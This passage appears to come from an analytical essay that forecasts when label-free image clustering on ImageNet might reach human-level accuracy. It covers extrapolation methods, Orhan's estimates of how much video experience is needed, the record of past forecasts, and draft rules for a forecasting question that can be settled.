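Clustering accuracy on ImageNet rose from 41.1% in March 2021 to 70.4% in November 2025, or 6.3 points a year. A straight line through those two results reaches 100% in 2030, which is implausible because the last few points are usually the hardest to gain. A logistic curve is more sensible because it is S-shaped and flattens out as it approaches 100%.

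On a logistic curve, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by the same amount every year. For an accuracy p, they are

log-odds = ln[ p / (1 − p) ]

This measure is 0 at 50%, 2.20 at 90% and 2.94 at 95%. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Convert the two results. An accuracy of 41.1% has log-odds of −0.36, and 70.4% has log-odds of 0.87.
2. Divide the gain, 1.23, by the four years and eight months between them. The pace is 0.26 a year.
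3. Divide the remaining distance by the pace. From 0.87 to 2.20 takes 5.1 years, which puts 90% at the end of 2030. From 0.87 to 2.94 takes 7.9 years, which puts 95% in late 2033.

This is only an illustration. A curve with two adjustable numbers fits any two points perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that accuracy follows a logistic curve. Other pairs of results give very different dates. The next table uses accuracies that Baydar and Akbas collected, except those for Self-Classifier and TURTLE with captions, which come from the OpenCodePapers leaderboard.

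| Results used | Log-odds gained per year | 90% accuracy | 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Classifier (41.1%, March 2021) and ICCE (70.4%, November 2025) | 0.26 | End of 2030 | Late 2033 |
| SCAN (39.9%, May 2020) and ICCE | 0.23 | Mid-2031 | Late 2034 |
| TEMI (61.6%, March 2023) and ICCE | 0.15 | Late 2034 | Late 2039 |
| MIM-Refiner (67.4%, February 2024) and ICCE | 0.08 | 2042 | 2051 |
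| Self-Classifier and TURTLE with captions (72.9%, June 2024) | 0.42 | Spring 2027 | Early 2029 |
| Best-fitting line through SCAN, Self-Classifier, TEMI, MIM-Refiner, TURTLE without captions (69.1%, June 2024) and ICCE | 0.27 | Around the start of 2030 | Autumn 2032 |

The predicted date for 90% accuracy can fall anywhere from 2027 to 2042. Using six results instead of two doesn't help much, because they don't lie on a line. The best-fit line gives an accuracy of 74.6% for November 2025, about four percentage points above what ICCE had reached.

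The method would also have failed in the past. In March 2021, extending the line from SCAN through Self-Classifier would have given a forecast of 44% for March 2023, about 18 points below the 61.6% that TEMI reached. Extending a new line from Self-Classifier through TEMI would then have given a forecast of 83% for November 2025, about 13 points above the 70.4% that ICCE reached. Much of the error came from the switch to vision transformers, and nothing in the earlier scores showed when that would happen.

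Supervised systems improved much faster than clustering has recently. The contest winners' top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, a gain of 0.47 in log-odds a year. At that pace, clustering would reach 90% accuracy in autumn 2028 and 95% in spring 2030, but there is little reason to expect it to improve that quickly.

#### A ceiling below 100%

The calculation so far assumes that accuracy can approach 100%. It probably can't, because wrong labels in ImageNet would limit even a perfect observer to 87.9%, and label-free systems can't easily learn those mistakes.

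To include a ceiling C, replace 1 − p with C − p in the formula. The dates below again use Self-Classifier and ICCE.

| Ceiling | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Late 2027 | Early 2029 | End of 2030 | Late 2033 |
| 95% | Early 2028 | Autumn 2029 | Spring 2032 | Never |
| 87.9% (perfect observer) | Autumn 2028 | End of 2031 | Never | Never |
| 81.2% (ICCE's clustering heads with correct neighbours) | Autumn 2031 | Never | Never | Never |

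The 81.2% from Baydar and Akbas is a limit for one backbone and one loss function, and better ones could exceed it. The 87.9% limit is harder to exceed. If it is roughly right, a label-free system will never score 90% against ImageNet's original labels, however well it recognises what is in the photographs. The dates for 90% and 95% would then make sense only with corrected labels, and researchers would have to rescore the older systems before fitting a curve to their scores.

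#### A new backbone

A better backbone could bring the forecast dates forward. Switching from a ResNet-50 to a vision transformer raised TEMI's accuracy by 0.53 in log-odds, which is about two years of progress at the rate of 0.26 a year. The same gain would raise ICCE's accuracy to about 80%.

DINOv3, the obvious next backbone to try, would probably help less. Its linear-probe accuracy is 88.4%, compared with 86.3% for the backbone in ICCE. If clustering accuracy rose by the same log-odds as probe accuracy, ICCE would score about 74%, a gain equal to about nine months of progress at the past rate. ICCE could gain more if DINOv3 mainly improves the choice of neighbours.

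The 0.26 pace already includes earlier jumps of this kind, so routinely adding new ones to it would be a mistake. A new backbone brings the dates forward only if it arrives sooner or helps more than the earlier ones did.

With a ceiling of 100%, the first curve gives about 76% for December 2026. A label-free result well below that would support the later dates in the first table. These later dates already seem more plausible for ImageNet's original labels, since progress has slowed and wrong labels limit the score.

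### How much visual experience a machine would need

Another approach is to estimate how much a system must see before it recognises objects as well as a person does. This is mostly relevant to a stricter version of the question, in which the machine has to learn from the kind of experience people have, because developers who only want accuracy can use billions of web images.

In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, Orhan (2021) collected 1,301 hours of video, or about 54 days. About 500 hours came from head cameras worn by three young children, and about 640 hours were films, which Orhan included because people watch films. The rest was mostly head-camera video from adults.

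Orhan trained networks on this video with two methods, DINO and temporal classification. DINO treats each frame as a separate picture. Temporal classification cuts the video into 16,279 episodes of just under five minutes and trains a network to identify which episode a frame came from. Frames from one episode often show the same things from different angles, so the network learns to ignore some of those differences.

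Orhan then fine-tuned the networks on 13 labelled ImageNet photographs per class to imitate the conditions of Karpathy's test. The target was 90% top-5 accuracy, a round number between the scores of the two human annotators. Networks trained on all the video reached 42.6% with temporal classification and 43.7% with DINO.

Orhan repeated the training with 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the video, plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the hours of video, and extended a straight line to 90% accuracy. The table gives the resulting estimates in years of video at 24 hours a day.

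| Labels used after training on video | Temporal classification | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 1% of ImageNet's labels | 900,000 years | 1.4 billion years |
| Fine-tuning on 2% | 6,400 years | 2.3 million years |
| Linear probe with all the labels | 3.9 years | 1,000 years |

The estimates are so large because accuracy rose slowly with more video. DINO's estimate implies a gain of about 4.6 points for every tenfold increase, so the missing 46 points require ten tenfold increases, or ten billion times as much video. A small change in the slope therefore changes the estimate greatly. If DINO had gained six points per tenfold increase, the estimate would be about eight million years instead of 1.4 billion. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.4 billion runs from 30 million to 300 billion years, and even that range assumes that accuracy keeps rising by the same amount with each tenfold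 increase.

Comparing slopes also puts DINO at a disadvantage for doing well with little video. DINO was about nine points ahead of temporal classification with 1.3 hours of video and about level with it at 1,301 hours. Its line is flatter because it started higher, and the flatter line gives it the larger estimate.

The estimates also depend on the target error and the number of labels. Requiring a top-5 error of 5% instead of 10% usually multiplied the estimates by at least ten, while doubling the share of labelled images from 1% to 2% divided them by more than a hundred. This sensitivity to labels complicates the comparison with people, because Karpathy had seen many teapots and heard them named long before the test, while the networks had only the 13 examples. The linear probe lowers the estimate for temporal classification to 3.9 years, which is shorter than a human childhood. Orhan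 sets that result aside because the human annotators had far fewer than a million labelled examples.

Orhan expected that using video from one person's life would raise the estimates, because it would be less varied than a mixture of films and recordings from many people. Better learning algorithms could lower them, as could the other senses and the ability to move around and handle things, which a camera doesn't capture.

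#### From a million years to 2.3

Two years later, Orhan (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*. The earlier experiment had increased only the amount of video. The new one also increased the size of the network and the resolution of the images, on the grounds that the brain has far more connections than the first networks had parameters, and the eye has far more receptors than their images had pixels.

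Orhan trained 78 masked autoencoders on up to 4,971 hours of video and fitted this formula to their accuracy:

accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁) × (a₂ log d + b₂) × (a₃ log r + b₃)

Here n is the amount of video, d is the number of parameters in the network, r is the number of pixels in each image, and the fit determines the a's and b's. Because the three factors multiply, extra video helps more when the network is larger and the images have more pixels.

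| | Video | Parameters | Image size | Top-5 accuracy, 1% of labels | Top-5 accuracy, 2% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network trained | 0.6 years | 0.6 billion | 476 × 476 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| First projection | 1.2 years | 1.3 billion | 672 × 672 | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| Second projection | 2.3 years | 2.5 billion | 952 × 952 | 83.5% | 93.6% |

The paper's main estimate, roughly human-level accuracy from 2.3 years of video, is the bottom-right figure. It requires twice as many labels as Karpathy had. With the same number of labels as Karpathy, the projected accuracy is 83.5%, below the 90% target.

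The formula can't hold much further either, because doubling all three quantities once more would take the projection with 2% of the labels past 100%, so the projection of 93.6% may already be too high.

Both papers' measurements can still be right. When Orhan kept the network small and the images at the original size, the new data again gave estimates of 1 million to 100 million years. The papers' estimates differ because of the assumption about whether networks and images grow along with the amount of video.

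Human accuracy on distorted pictures was harder to match. People average 72.3% on distorted and redrawn ImageNet pictures in 16 broad classes. Orhan's largest projection, for a model with 15.8 billion parameters trained on 14.2 years of video, was 70.6% even with extra ImageNet labels. With only the practice pictures that people had, the projection was 45.0%.

#### Children's head-camera video since 2023

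A data requirement gives a date only if somebody collects the data. Orhan's collection grew nearly fourfold between 2021 and 2023, mainly because of Ego4D, a set of 3,670 hours of head-camera video from 923 people. At that rate, it would have reached the 20,000 hours in the second projection by about August 2025. But some of the newest work uses less video, so it doesn't test the projection.

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on 868 hours of video from BabyView, a collection of recordings from 34 young children. The network receives one full frame and 10% of another frame from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the later frame. To do that, it must use the first frame to determine what things look like and the few visible patches of the later frame to determine how they have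 moved.

The researchers can then find objects by shifting one small patch of the input, such as part of a cup, and seeing which other pixels the network predicts will move with it. The network rivalled several supervised systems at separating objects from their surroundings, and it was over 90% accurate at identifying which of two points was farther away. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

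These results suggest that a few months of a child's visual experience contain enough information to learn about motion, depth and object boundaries. Grouping whippets together requires much more than finding their edges. Aw and colleagues say that other self-supervised methods, when trained on children's video, remain far below human ability and do much worse than similar methods trained on curated collections such as ImageNet. They suggest that blur, camera movement, hidden objects and the small number of places a child visits may be the cause.

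The order of training can help as well. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) describes networks trained on video that starts blurred and grey and gradually gains sharpness and colour, imitating how infants' sight develops. Adding this stage before ordinary self-supervised training improved object recognition, including for networks trained on infants' head-camera video. An estimate of the hours a machine needs therefore applies to one training method and can fall when someone finds a better one.

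Even the number of hours is ambiguous, because a network can be trained on the same video many times. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) compares a network trained on BabyView with an earlier one trained on about 472 hours of video from three children. The BabyView network was trained on 2.7 million clips, counting repeats. The earlier network had less video but was trained on about 405 million samples, roughly 150 times as many. The study tests how networks react to surprising events, so it doesn't settle how much repetition helps with recognising objects.

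### How public forecasts of image classification did

Forecasters have made many predictions about supervised image classification, and enough of them have come due to check. Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be* (2020) collected forecasts from 74 people on a website where anyone can submit probabilities for future events. Their median for June 2021 was 86.6% top-1 accuracy, and the result was 86.78%. For January 2022, forecasters on Metaculus expected 87%, and the result was 88.3%. (Both results appear to cover only networks trained without extra images, since the overall records were higher.)

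Metaculus also defined an index of progress on image classification, and people forecast its value for several dates in *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020) and its sequels. Another Metaculus question (2021) concerned one-shot classification, in which systems get a single labelled picture of each new class, on the miniImageNet benchmark.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
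|---|---|---|
| ImageNet top-1, June 2021 | 86.6% | 86.78% |
| ImageNet top-1, January 2022 | 87% | 88.3% |
| Index, June 2021 | 116 | 118.29 |
| Index, January 2022 | 124 | 121.13 |
| Index, February 2023 | 131 | 128.94 |
| One-shot miniImageNet, December 2024 | 88.1% | 86.1% |

Three forecasts were too low and three were too high. The misses look small because the scores could not vary much. In January 2022, the best network made about 10% fewer errors than forecasters expected. The forecasts were too high for the last two questions in the table, which closed nearly two years before their results, but two questions are too few to establish a pattern.

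Open Philanthropy (2023) reviewed 69 questions with clear results from a wider tournament on AI progress that it had commissioned from Metaculus. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Overall, they did only a little better than chance. On a scale where spreading probability evenly over all values scores zero, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus. There was no clear sign that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those under a year ahead. These results don't show how accurate forecasts five or ten years ahead would be, and those are the ones that matter for clustering.

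A forecast over a longer period can soon be checked. In forecasts that closed in February 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 204 for the index in December 2026, with a 50% chance of a value between 176 and 247. The index rose by 6.4 points a year between June 2021 and February 2023. At that pace, it would reach only about 153 by December 2026, so the forecasters must have expected progress to speed up a great deal.

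Forecasters on Metaculus also expected top-1 accuracy on ImageNet to reach 93.7% by December 2026. To achieve that, a network would have to repeat about 2,900 of the roughly 6,000 validation labels that reviewers have judged wrong. Forecasters can reasonably expect a network to learn these errors only if it is trained on labels.

Neither Metaculus nor Manifold, another public forecasting site, appears to have a question about classifying ImageNet without labels. The nearest is again on one-shot miniImageNet, where 35 people on Metaculus gave a median forecast of 91% for December 2026. Unlike clustering systems, the systems in that test still get one labelled picture per class, which shows that the class exists.

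## How to write a question that can be settled

The hard part of writing a public forecasting question about classifying ImageNet without labels is the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide the answer. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* suggest checking whether a clairvoyant, given the question, could look ahead and give a definite answer. "Will machines match humans at classifying images without labels by 2030?" fails this test because the clairvoyant would first have to ask which labels, which humans and which images.

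Experienced writers also write questions that can't be settled. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, which means it cancelled them without an answer. One of these, *When will an AI program be better than humans*, was about making forecasts on the site, and 185 people had made predictions on it.

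### Labels and training images

A rule against "labelled training data" leaves room for dispute. ICCE satisfies it, but TURTLE's best result does so only if captions don't count as labels. Someone would probably also propose DINOv3 with a linear probe, arguing that the backbone was trained without labels. The writer has to specify whether labels are allowed at each stage where they could be used.

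The choice of settings is the hardest of these to police, because outsiders can't tell whether developers looked at labelled accuracy while tuning a system. A workable rule is to require developers to finalize all settings before anyone selects the test photographs.

A question needs a rule about training data. Metaculus put the restriction "amongst models not trained on extra data" in the title of its question on one-shot classification. The wording is clear, but whoever settles the question still needs a reliable record of which models qualify. Papers With Code 2's *Image Classification on ImageNet*, a copy of an older leaderboard, has "No" in its extra-data column for the top three systems, Florence, Meta Pseudo Labels and BiT-L. All three in fact trained on huge collections from outside ImageNet, so a system's own paper is a safer source.

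The writer also has to decide whether to allow training on images that people have gathered and sorted. Banning them would exclude DINOv2 and therefore ICCE. Near-copies of the test photographs are a bigger problem for systems trained on captions, since the caption may contain the answer.

### The benchmark, the score and the number of groups

If a question required 90% accuracy "on ImageNet", people could argue today for either answer, because ICCE passes that mark on 100 classes but not on all 1,000. Research papers are often just as ambiguous. In *Automatically Extracting Scientific Metrics with LLMs*, Duan and Guerzhoy collected 200 ImageNet papers to test how well software could find each one's top-1 accuracy. Ambiguous references to the dataset and missing top-1 figures were among the common causes of error.

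A perfect observer could score at most 87.9% on the full benchmark because some of its labels are wrong, so a 90% threshold is too high. The question writer should either use corrected labels or set the threshold well below 87.9%.

A question needs to specify both the number of groups and the rule for matching them to classes, because a useless grouping can score 100% under majority voting if the number of groups is unlimited. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" among the ways a question can miss the uncertainty it was meant to capture, and this is an extreme case. Requiring one-to-one matching and exactly as many groups as classes prevents it.

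Small slips in wording also matter. Manifold's *Will SotA on PaperBench (Code-Dev) surpass 75% in 2025?* is one of the better benchmark questions. It concerns a test of how well AI can replicate research papers, and it specifies the variant, the score and the deadline, with two extra weeks for late reports. But one line sets the threshold at 75.0% "or greater", while another requires a score that has "surpassed" 75.0%, so people could have disputed the outcome if the top score had been exactly 75.0%.

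### Which people, and how big a lead

"Human level" is the vaguest term in the question. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that AI developers' reports may claim scores "above human average" without saying how expert those humans were. Their reporting standard covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but its rules on human baselines suit ImageNet just as well. Under these rules, a report should describe the people tested and how they were recruited, give their scores, explain how the testers got them to perform well, and list any differences from the AI's test. A report without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

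*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and giving them the same instructions, examples, response format and tools as the AI.

Choosing between representative adults and trained people as the human comparison could shift the date by years on ImageNet, as it did for supervised systems. Representative adults are the right comparison for sorting photographs without class names, because the aim is to learn which groups people form by themselves. Trained people are a better comparison if the question is whether machines can tell 120 breeds of dog apart.

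Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* recommends comparing each system with the full distribution of human scores. This would help on ImageNet, where even trained people's scores differ by several points. A question could then require a system to beat the median person, or nine people in ten.

The rules also need a margin of error. An accuracy of 96% measured on 1,000 photographs is uncertain by about 1.2 points either way, which is many times the machine's lead in the first better-than-human result, in 2015. The writer should either set a minimum lead or state that any lead counts.

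Matching groups to classes raises clustering scores more when there are fewer photographs, so people and machines have to sort the same number. By a rough calculation, randomly sorting 1,000 photographs from 100 classes into 100 groups would score about 13%, compared with about 3% for the full validation set.

### Who may report the result

For years, a question writer could point to Papers with Code, a free site that tracked the best published result on each benchmark. It had 1,500 leaderboards, according to Coursera. While the site was running, Metaculus settled its question about the ImageNet record as of June 14, 2021 on June 15.

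Meta, which owned Papers with Code, shut it down around July 24, 2025. CodeSOTA wants to replace it, but its article *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* acknowledges that no single replacement exists. The archived data is still useful for history but can't show the current record.

Several Metaculus benchmark questions were open or overdue at the time. *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), about competition mathematics problems, was due on June 29, 2025. Metaculus moved the date to August 29 and still hadn't settled the question in October. *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022) was due on June 30 and was still unsettled in November. Both original dates fell before the closure, so the closure can't have caused Metaculus to miss them, though it may have added to the delay. The next test is *What will be the state-of-the-art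 performance on image classification on ImageNet* (2020), which has 78 forecasters and is scheduled for December 13, 2026.

None of the would-be replacements could safely settle a question about learning without labels:

- OpenCodePapers has kept the leaderboard for unsupervised classification on ImageNet. ICCE isn't on it, the top entry used captions, and the second entry has no date.
- CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1K* gives 2026 as the year for all 22 of its models, including ResNet-50, which dates from 2015. Anyone using it to find when a network first passed 90% would be years out.
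- Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, describes a revival by an engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It had about 3,000 results after its first week. In a discussion on Hacker News (2026), Niels explained that AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, that he alone checks the results, and that he had so far covered only high-impact papers. A specialist clustering paper could easily be missing.

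It is safer to let any public paper count and to use leaderboards only to find candidates. This also fits Metaculus's default policy of settling questions by the true answer rather than by what a named source reports, unless the writer specifically requests otherwise.

A question that relies on one source can get a clearly wrong answer. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a betting market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one in time, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to confirm it, so the market paid out as though there had been no launch.

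A benchmark and a competition built on it can also produce different results. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* counted only the entry that won a particular prize, so a commercial model's score on the same puzzles didn't count. The market resolved "No". In another Manifold market, on the best AI model, the writer hadn't decided whether to use an independent evaluation or the highest score anyone reported.

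Leaving the decision to named people is risky too. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve "Yes" if either Paul Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky, both AI researchers, acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders argued about whether a new model could qualify on the previous year's problems, which it might have seen in training, until Christiano ruled that only a system built before the 2025 contest would count. Yudkowsky had earlier objected to a related challenge's requirement that the AI be open source, because such a rule can produce a "No" when the ability already exists. Requiring an outside team to rerun an image classifier has the same drawback, but is probably worthwhile when the developers choose their own settings.

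### When nobody runs the test

Missing data is a common reason for a question to fail. Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 questions that their software had written, and three needed annulling, all because the data wasn't available. A US government shutdown had stopped one source from collecting it, and in the other two cases the permitted sources didn't publish the figure. A question comparing clustering systems with people would have the same problem today, since the figure for human performance is missing.

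If a question defaulted to "No" because nobody had run the test, readers would take the answer as evidence that machines had fallen short. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey instead estimated when a task would be feasible, which avoids this problem, but feasibility is hard to observe.

Annulling the question is more honest, and a second question can cover whether anyone will run the human test by the deadline. Better still, whoever wants the forecast could pay for the test. Sorting 1,000 photographs at 26 seconds each takes about seven hours, so testing 30 people would take around 220 hours and cost about $5,400 at $25 an hour. The platform's staff can't be expected to run the test, since Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to settle.

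Rules for a leaderboard that disappears are easier to write. One Manifold question depended on LMArena, which ranks chat models. Its writer promised to use an obvious successor if the site closed, and to void the question if there wasn't one. That is sensible, although several sites may claim to be the successor, as happened with Papers with Code.

### Three draft questions

All three drafts use the same rules for evidence, which exclude leaderboards. A paper or technical report must describe the system and its training data before January 1, 2030. A team with no ties to the developers must then get a qualifying result with the same system by April 1, 2030.

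#### Strict: no labels or captions

*Before January 1, 2030, will a system trained without labels or captions sort ImageNet photographs more accurately than people do?*

1. No part of the system may learn from class labels, captions, file names or other text, and neither may any model used to select its training images. Unlabelled images are allowed even if people chose them, except for the test photographs.
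2. The developers fix the code and all settings before the organisers draw the test photographs.
3. The organisers make three piles of 1,000 photographs. Each pile has ten photographs from each of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They come from the validation photographs on which Volkov and colleagues found exactly one class and a correct label.
4. The system and the people get the same piles and have to form 100 groups. Neither gets class names, labelled examples or a separate set of photographs from the chosen classes. Both may use unlabelled ImageNet training photographs from all 1,000 classes mixed together.
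5. At least 30 adults take part, ten or more per pile. They are a representative sample of one country's adults with an upper secondary education. They have up to ten hours each and earn a bonus for accuracy.
6. The score is clustering accuracy with one-to-one matching, averaged over the three piles. The answer is "Yes" if the system scores higher than the average person and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is entirely above zero.
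7. If nobody publishes the human test, the question is annulled. If somebody does but no system qualifies, the answer is "No".

ICCE's 93.7% on 100 classes wouldn't count under rule 4, because ICCE was trained only on photographs of those classes, and selecting those photographs required labels.

A "Yes" would be good evidence that a machine can find ImageNet's categories at least as well as people can when neither is told what the categories are. It wouldn't show that the machine recognises everyday objects as well as people do, since it could do better than people on dog breeds but worse on chairs. A "No" would be harder to interpret, because the system might have found sensible groups that differ from ImageNet's. The date of a "Yes" would also be a poor measure of general AI progress, as few large labs seem to be working on this task.

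#### Middle: a classifier trained with labels

*Before January 1, 2030, will a network trained without labels or captions, with a linear probe added, classify ImageNet photographs more accurately than a trained person?*

1. The backbone follows the first rule of the strict question. The developers then freeze it and train a linear probe with ImageNet's 1.28 million training labels and no others.
2. The test uses the 2,000 photographs that the five people in Shankar and colleagues' study labelled, half from ImageNet's validation set and half from ImageNet-V2.
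3. The score is multi-label accuracy, averaged over the two halves. Reviewers who don't know where an answer came from check every answer that isn't in the answer key, and then rescore the network and the people.
4. The human figure is the median of the five people, which was about 95.3% in the original study.
5. The answer is "Yes" if the network scores at least one point higher than that median person, and "No" if every network tested falls short. If nobody tests a qualifying network, the question is annulled.

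The one-point lead is roughly equal to the 95% margin of error if, on about 100 of the 2,000 photographs, either the network or the person is right but not both.

This question would track how good self-supervised features are getting, and it is easy to settle because the human scores already exist. We would learn very little from it about classifying images without labels, because the probe uses over a million labels, or about people in general, because the five people tested weren't typical.

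#### Broad: captions allowed

*Before January 1, 2030, will a system that learned from captions, without labelled images, classify ImageNet photographs more accurately than a trained person?*

1. The system may train on captions and any other text that people wrote for their own purposes. It may not train on images that people labelled in order to build or test a classifier.
2. The developers describe the training data in enough detail to check this, and remove near-copies of the test photographs.
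3. The system gets one photograph at a time and the full list of 1,000 class names. The developers publish the names and any sentences around them before scoring, and they may not use validation labels to choose the wording.
4. The photographs, the score, the human figure and the required lead are the same as in the middle question, as are the rules for "No" and annulment.

The first rule excludes BASIC and CoCa, which used Google's labelled images. The second excludes chat models with unpublished training data, such as GPT-4o. This is a real drawback, because many people would think of a chat model first.

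A "Yes" would show that ordinary text from the web can replace labels made for the purpose, which is useful to anyone building a classifier. It wouldn't show that a machine can learn categories without being told about them, and the improvement might come only from more captions. The comparison also favours the five people, because they had labelled examples to look at. A fairer version would give people only the class names, as Radford and colleagues did with cats and dogs, but nobody seems to have done that for ImageNet.

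### How current systems would do

The table shows how the best systems described so far would settle each question, along with two variants. The estimates assume that multi-label accuracy is about nine points above top-1 accuracy and falls by five to eight points on ImageNet-V2, as in Shankar and colleagues' study.

| Question | Best current system | Human figure | Answer today |
|---|---|---|---|
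| Strict | ICCE: 70.4% on all 1,000 classes, not tested on the piles | Missing | Annulled |
| Middle | DINOv3: about 92–94% (estimate) | 95.3%, so 96.3% needed | Probably "No" |
| Middle, validation photographs only | DINOv3: about 96% (estimate) | 95.7%, so 96.7% needed | Too close to call |
| Broad | Perception Encoder: about 94% on the validation half, probably lower on ImageNet-V2 (estimate) | 95.3%, so 96.3% needed | Probably "No" |
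| Broad, people given only class names | Perception Encoder, as above | Missing | Annulled |

Leaving out ImageNet-V2 turns the middle question from a probable "No" into a toss-up, even though the system and the people are the same. Replacing the five people with Karpathy's 5.1% top-5 error, and letting any lead count, would change the answers even more. The middle question would have resolved "Yes" in 2021, and the broad one would have come close to "Yes".
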